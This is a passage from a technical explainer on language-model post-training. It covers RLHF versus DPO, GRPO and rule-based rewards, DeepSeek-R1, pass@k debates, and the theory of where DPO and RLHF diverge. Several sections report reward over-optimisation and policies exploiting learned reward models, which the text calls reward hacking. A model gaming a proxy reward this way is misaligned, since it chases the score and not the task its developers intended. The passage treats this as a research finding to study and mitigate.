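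The reward model results fit less well with the case for RLHF. When used to pick the best of 16 answers, the 70B reward model improved scores by 10.3 points and the 13B model by 5.8. Very little of that difference remained after PPO training, apart from a gain on school maths problems from 53% to 58%.

These experiments also tested whether a reward model can help improve a policy using prompts without labelled answers. A large reward model could when the prompts were similar to those in the test. With prompts from the training set of the GSM8K maths benchmark, a 70B reward model helped raise the policy's score from 46% to 62%. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with maths prompts than with the prompts it was trained on, probably because it did not generalise to maths.

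### Later comparisons

Later results are less favourable to PPO. The Tülu 3 team found in late 2024 that PPO with a learned reward scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower. They had not tuned PPO much and thought more tuning or compute could improve it, but chose DPO for preference training because it needed less compute.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on small models. PPO's average score was 0.24 higher than DPO's for SmolLM-3B and 0.22 lower for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither method changed either model's average score by more than 0.14, so the comparison is a weak test of what PPO can do.

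*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), the largest controlled study of 2026, compared eight methods in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models. Its online methods were variants of GRPO, and it did not run PPO. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best GRPO variant scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. But DPO was slightly ahead for the smallest model, there was no online run for the largest one, and on harder maths problems the five main methods were within 0.54 points of one another. Because the training task was maths with checkable answers, the study is better evidence about online training than about learned rewards.

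Two other papers used a learned reward to label pairs for DPO, and reached opposite conclusions about using it online. *WildReward* (2026) reports clear gains when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to compare, and almost none from a fixed set. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model for Danish, the fixed set gave a steady improvement of about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to online training amplifying the reward model's biases. The policy has more chances to find the reward model's mistakes when every new answer is scored than when a fixed dataset is labelled once.

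### What happens when the policy optimises too hard

The main objection to RLHF is over-optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues had already seen in their summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the team used to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the answers with the gold model.

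The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score is 1.4 at a divergence of 4, peaks at 1.8 at a divergence of about 20, and is back to zero at about 148. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the peak later and higher. Making the policy larger did not make the peak come earlier.

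For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed a similar curve, d · (a − b · d). The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Under simple assumptions, they make the real gain smaller than predicted, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra length stops being useful.

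They give an example of best-of-n sampling with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer has the highest proxy score at n = 10, but worse answers score higher at larger n. The last row shows a limit of the method: the gold model, which is only a stand-in for human judgement, scores the pothole above the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

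*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained on medical questions with a reward based on written grading criteria. The model's gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. This decline is not inevitable, because optimising against a proxy does no harm if the proxy's only error is a constant added to every score (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

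### What can delay the fall

The KL penalty may help less than its role in the objective suggests. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds generally, it weakens Xu and colleagues' argument that the penalty protects PPO from bad answers outside the data.

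More preference data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M, since a larger divergence gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. They tested best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy, and the budget may not carry over to PPO, which Gao and colleagues found uses up much more divergence for the same improvement.

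Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. DPO users can collect new labels too, but a reward model trained on each batch can score many more answers than people labelled. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

### DPO over-optimises too

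Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. This weakens the case for choosing DPO to avoid over-optimisation. Rafailov was also the lead author of the original DPO paper. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's.

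As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO declined least. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

They explain this with an example like the one from Xu and colleagues. Suppose the data contains two labels, one ranking answer A above answer B and the other ranking B above A. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives a third answer. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined.

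Developers also can't easily tell from the training statistics when DPO has gone too far. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. A fixed reward model's score can mislead in the same way, so in both cases developers have to judge the policy's actual answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO improved performance up to a point that varied by task, after which more training hurt. The team therefore tried several learning rates and dataset sizes. PPO has no single best stopping point either. When Ivison and colleagues kept training with it, scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval kept improving while scores on maths and precise instruction-following fell.

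## The case for rewards computed by a rule

A reward model estimates quality from a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that trains against it long enough will find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Supporters of rule-based rewards see no need for an estimate when a question has a right answer. A program can compare the answer with a key or run the code, and it applies the same standard as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi add that such a reward takes little compute and needs no human annotation, and that developers have widely assumed it is difficult to game.

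The number of answers in a large training run is another reason to score them with a program. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone, produced about 5.3 million answers during training. People would have needed some 89,000 hours to judge them at a minute each. A reward model could also have scored them all, but only by extrapolating from judgements of older text.

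Developers still have to find problems with known answers or good tests. For part of its data, the *DeepSeek-R1* team collected more than 7,600 programming problems from two competition sites that keep their test cases private. The team had an earlier model write programs to generate candidate tests. It then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

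### One training step

Most RLVR runs use GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek. A step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each.
3. The verifier compares each final answer with the key and returns a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training program turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each one with the rest of its group.
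5. It makes every token of the answers with positive advantages more probable and every token of the others less probable, using the same clipping as PPO.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose 3 of 8 answers are correct. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each incorrect one gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. Other groups of eight work out like this:

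| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure gets a strong push downwards. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

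These empty groups are common. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% will contain only correct answers, while at 50% fewer than 1% will be empty. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the policy solves some of the time. DAPO discards the empty groups and samples replacements, which takes roughly three to six times as many answers per batch. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first example would be +0.625 and −0.375.

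GRPO has no value network, which saves a lot of memory because PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy. The DeepSeek team also doubted that a value network could predict the final reward from a partial response when the reasoning is long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In the team's test on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and nearly as well after tuning. This supports the view that GRPO is more convenient, but not that it gets much better results than a tuned PPO.

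In one current recipe, Kazakov and Javat (*Structure Over Scale*, 2026) sample eight answers per problem, use no KL penalty and give a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They also penalise faults such as repetition or an empty chain of reasoning, but keep these penalties smaller than the reward for a correct answer.

The incorrect answers are useful as well. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards them and trains the model to imitate the correct ones, including any bad habits they contain. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, explain how GRPO can avoid this. Take any feature of an answer, such as an invalid shortcut, that appears in k⁺ of the n correct answers and k⁻ of the G − n incorrect ones. Up to a positive factor, GRPO changes the feature's probability in proportion to

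k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose a shortcut appears in 2 of the 3 correct answers and 4 of the 5 incorrect ones. Its rate among correct answers minus its rate among incorrect ones is 0.67 − 0.80 = −0.13, so GRPO makes the shortcut less common. Rejection fine-tuning would make it more common, because it trains only on the correct answers, two of which use the shortcut.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence for rule-based rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The team trained one of them, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning but no SFT. They suspected that human demonstrations would limit what the model could discover, partly because people often leave out the steps in which they check and reconsider their work.

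R1-Zero's reward combined the answer checks described earlier with the format reward, which required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags but did not constrain the content. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models scored final answers or individual steps. The team had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model in response would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the pipeline.

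Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers per problem, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward did not directly depend on them. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. The run cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

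The model was hard to use, however. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it did poorly on open-ended requests. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| 1. SFT on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
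| 3. SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The last two columns show results on tests of general helpfulness, with a version of GPT-4 as judge. In stage 2, the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This kept the reasoning readable, but in a test on a smaller model it made coding slightly worse.

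The team used learned rewards again in stage 4. A helpfulness reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3, scored responses to general prompts, and a separate model scored safety. Rules still scored maths, coding and logic. The team used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

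Rule-based rewards raised AIME accuracy by 15 points in stage 2 but did little to improve scores on the helpfulness tests, and the ArenaHard score fell. Helpfulness scores rose most in stage 4, which combined rule-based and learned rewards and added new prompts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the learned rewards. Still, DeepSeek clearly did not think rules were enough for a general assistant.

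R1-Zero's gains also depended on its base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of maths and code, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The team suggests that this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Critics of RLVR say it does little more than select among solutions the base model can already produce.

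### Does it teach new abilities?

To test this criticism, researchers compare models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k also counts solutions that a model rarely produces. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 1% chance of passing it at k = 1 but about a 92% chance at k = 256.

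Drawing exactly k answers would give a noisy result, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 3 correct answers out of 8, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 tries.

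The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on held-out problems along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so the narrowing mostly came late, when there was little left to gain in pass@1.

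Several checks support the conclusion that RLVR mainly made existing solutions more likely. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its base model solved all of those and four more. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard school maths problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. A model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base at every k, which shows that pass@k can detect a real expansion in the problems a model can solve.

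Other parts of the case are weaker. The claim that the base model could easily have written the trained model's answers is based on a probability analysis of only two problems. The crossover also doesn't appear in all of the team's results. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, the GRPO model trained for 150 steps was still a point ahead of its base at k = 256. The team left open whether much more training could reverse the pattern.

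### Why the curves cross

RLVR can lower pass@k because it moves probability between strategies that work on different problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models a policy as a mixture of strategies. Training multiplies each strategy's share by the exponential of its average success, much as the best RLHF policy reweights answers by reward.

Suppose strategy A is the only way to solve 70% of the problems, strategy B is the only way to solve the rest, and each always works on its own problems. A base model that uses them equally often has a pass@1 of 50%. If training raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 66%, but the model's success rate on B's problems falls from 50% to 10%. With 16 tries, the base model solves nearly all the problems and the trained model solves about 94%.

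Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 must make the policy worse at some problem. The result fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because the policy can then switch to it without getting worse at any problem. Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can do. But Liu assumes a fixed list of strategies, so the analysis doesn't cover training that creates a new one, for example by combining two old ones.

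*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion of a model's abilities as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of tries. This definition is too strict to be very useful. Language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so hardly any problem would qualify. In practice, researchers argue about whether the base model could find the solution in a realistic number of tries.

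### Replies and longer runs

The main reply in 2025 was ProRL, a recipe for training much longer on varied tasks while periodically resetting the reference model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with letters drawn on a grid. In that paper's own experiment, training in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems that required new strategies.

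Abdulsalam and colleagues built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on the rules of an artificial language, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to teach the model to reduce long words to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

Even with 1,024 tries, the original model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", and these shortcuts were valid when checked against the rules. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts.

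The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. Out of 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 tries, while the model before GRPO rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. The trained model also correctly used one kind of shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required. These are good examples of training that builds a new procedure out of familiar steps. However, the tasks favour that result because the token limit ruled out the method the model already knew.

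The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 tries, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before it. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. The gap was narrowing by 256 tries, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. But the trained model was still ahead at a number of tries where Yue and colleagues usually found that the original model had overtaken the trained one.

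*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the older pattern. With 64 tries at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the RLVR-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result. However, 30 problems are too few for a precise comparison, and ProRL's supporters would have recommended a longer run. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also found that RLVR changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

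*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence against the idea that RLVR only makes a model's already likely answers more likely. The team compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but its lead was gone by k = 256, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. The team then sharpened the base model directly, using a sampling method that favours its already likely answers, but this brought no consistent gain on AIME.

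Next, they let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. With 256 tries, the combination also solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model had therefore learned choices that were useful on problems it no longer solved alone. The combination runs both models at every token, so this result doesn't prove that GRPO created new lines of reasoning.

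The dispute was still open in November 2026, according to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how well the base model can already do the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also favours this explanation. The crossovers above come mostly from competition maths and similar benchmarks, where base models can solve many of the problems given enough tries. The clearest expansions come from puzzles, circuits and specifications, where the starting model was weak or its usual method could not work.

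Pass@1 matters more than pass@256 to most users, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is only useful to someone who can pick it out. Developers who want new abilities should pay more attention to hard problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that these added little to average performance during training but did the most to expand what the model could solve. GRPO's groups of attempts are also most often all wrong on these problems, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that a policy can only improve on attempts it has already sampled. Longer runs and larger groups give the policy more chances to find a first correct answer.

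## Whether direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning reach the same answer

In the derivation of DPO, the same policy minimises the DPO loss and maximises the RLHF objective. This requires that the network can represent that policy, labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover enough of the possible answers, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both methods reach the best possible policy given unlimited data and flexible enough models. Real training runs don't meet these conditions, so the two methods can produce different policies.

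### Where the assumptions enter

The formula for the best policy comes from minimising a KL divergence over every possible distribution of answers. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, and making one answer more probable also changes the probability of many others. The model therefore cannot represent some distributions, and the best policy may be one of them.

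The derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a labeller prefers each one. Real preferences don't always follow this model, but RLHF normally fits its reward model with the same formula, so the mismatch doesn't by itself give either method an advantage.

The example from Xu and colleagues showed that coverage matters, because the DPO loss can't correct a policy that favours answers nobody has compared. Links between the compared answers matter too. If labellers compare only A with B, and C with D, the loss doesn't determine how probable A should be relative to C, however many labels they give. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends its results from single pairs to whole policies by requiring that comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other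 answers. With one pair per prompt, the loss constrains only the relative probability of those two answers, and the rest of the policy depends on how the network generalises.

Exact optimisation gives the right policy only if the labels occur in the right proportions. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, about 73% of labels should favour A, and the loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1. But *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that some public datasets have only one label per pair. The loss then keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward grows, and the policy that minimises it doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. In practice, DPO policies stay near the reference model partly because developers stop training early or use weight decay (which keeps parameters small), neither of which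 is part of the derivation.

### Networks that cannot represent the best policy

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when no setting of the network's parameters matches the true reward, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predictions come closest to the labellers' choices, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which answers the developer chose to compare, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same and the number of labels is unlimited.

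Their example has three answers and a policy with a single parameter, θ. The policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, and starts at θ = 0. It can only make A more probable by making B less probable. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. DPO raises θ to fit them, which also lowers the probability of A, the best answer. With β at 1, the policies are:

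| Answer | True reward | Reference model | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| B | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

The last column assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards. In that case, RLHF can't reduce the average reward. Leaving the policy unchanged incurs no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must earn more reward.

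The DPO result depends on a lopsided dataset. DPO would lower θ and improve the policy if most comparisons were between A and B, or if all three comparisons were equally common, as they would be in pairs sampled from this reference model. The reference model gives each answer a third of the probability, so the example still shows that good coverage of the answers isn't enough.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified method that adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer. These numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the part that should change the policy.

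Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The tests compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the same policy as RLHF. The theory behind AuxDPO applies best when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model.

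### Weak policies and weak reward models

RLHF has a second network that can fall short, the reward model. Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better with unlimited data when either network, or both, is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
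| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

They illustrate the two unequal cases with three answers. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. Suppose the policy network is limited so that the log-probability of C is always halfway between those of A and B. The network can then make C rare only by concentrating probability on A or on B.

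With β at 0.1, RLHF trains the policy to give the same good answer, either A or B, almost every time, which raises the objective from 0.67 to 0.89. DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Labels comparing A with B are evenly split, so favouring either one fits those labels less well. Favouring A improves the fit to comparisons of A with C but worsens the fit to comparisons of B with C.

Suppose the reward model has this limitation and the policy network does not. The reward model gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy at 0.67. DPO learns to split nearly all the probability between A and B and reaches 0.96.

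If the reward and policy networks are both limited but can represent the same rewards, RLHF and standard DPO reach the same policy, and online DPO can do better than both. Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy network is too weak, DPO can't always match RLHF, even with fresh samples.

One argument for RLHF is that a policy has a harder task than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score a finished answer. At each token, the policy also has to account for how the answer is likely to continue and what reward the continuation would earn. But developers don't always use networks of the same size. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion.

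Limited data can also separate the methods, even if both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of a separate reward model can shrink roughly as

k · log(d) / n

while the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks only as d / n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the numerators are about 92 and 10,000. DPO does worse because its target mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities, and many more features can affect that mixture. But the faster rate requires a fitting method designed to find a few relevant features, which isn't how developers usually train reward models.

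The team tested the theory with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF with the true reward beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and when both were. In another test, with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

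These results match the theory, but the team created the weaknesses deliberately, so a developer can't use the results to judge which weakness matters more in a real system. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the sentiment classifier's own scores.

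### When the RLHF optimum fails to minimise the DPO loss

Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. This doesn't always happen, because RLHF starts from the reference model's preferences:

log(π*(y_c|x) / π*(y_r|x)) = log(π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) + (r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) / β

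With β at 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, the last term is 10. If the reference model's log-ratio is −12, the optimal RLHF policy's is −2, so that policy still gives the rejected answer about seven times as often as the chosen one. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO would keep pushing the ratio up, so the optimal RLHF policy would not minimise the DPO loss.

This is true if every label favours the same answer, but the reference model's ranking does not cause it. If 73% of labels favour the chosen answer, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward difference of 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a log-ratio of −2, where RLHF also has its optimum. If all the labels favour the chosen answer, the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio rises above −2, and would do so even if the reference model had started at +12. The proof relies on showing that moving more probability to the chosen answer lowers the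 loss, which is true of any pair whose labels all favour the same answer, whether or not the proposed condition holds. This is therefore the problem that Hu and colleagues describe.

Yang and colleagues also estimated that 45.5% of pairs in one dataset violate their condition, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. However, the average reward term in the formula was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. With a difference that small, the Bradley–Terry model would predict nearly random labels. The reward scores were probably not on the scale the formula requires, and the 45.5% is mostly a count of pairs where the reference model already gave the rejected answer a higher probability, which can happen just because that answer is shorter.

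Their work shows that a low DPO loss doesn't mean the policy gives the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. If training raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's from −12 to −5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the rejected answer is still about 148 times as probable. RLHF can also leave the rejected answer more probable, because of its KL penalty.

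### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also make the chosen answer less probable than it was before training. With β at 0.1, suppose the log-probabilities change as follows:

| Answer | Before | After | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | −42 | −60 | −18 | −1.8 |

The margin is 1.3, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24, but the chosen answer is now about 148 times less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Lambert shows a training run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin also widened while the chosen answers' log-probability gradually fell.

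Displacement can occur even when DPO agrees with RLHF. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the best RLHF policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29. B would be the chosen answer in a comparison with A, but it loses probability because C is better still. Displacement is harmful when the lost probability goes to worse answers.

Razin and colleagues found that this can happen even with one prompt and answers of a single token. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one prompt. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

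| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The result in the third row is harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing the same answer. In the other rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar answers made answers with a different or opposite meaning more probable.

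The reason is that a language model represents tokens as vectors, and tokens with related meanings often have similar vectors. Suppose each vector were just one number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The model multiplies each number by its internal state, h, to get the token's score, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h. At h = 0, each token has a probability of 33%. At h = 1, "Never" has 4%, "No" has 11% and "Yes" has 84%. The model now prefers "No" to "Never", as intended, but usually answers "Yes".

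For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the model's internal states at each token. Let H_c be the sum of these states over the chosen answer and H_r the sum over the rejected one. Their score is

H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

The score is higher when the model represents the two answers more similarly, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

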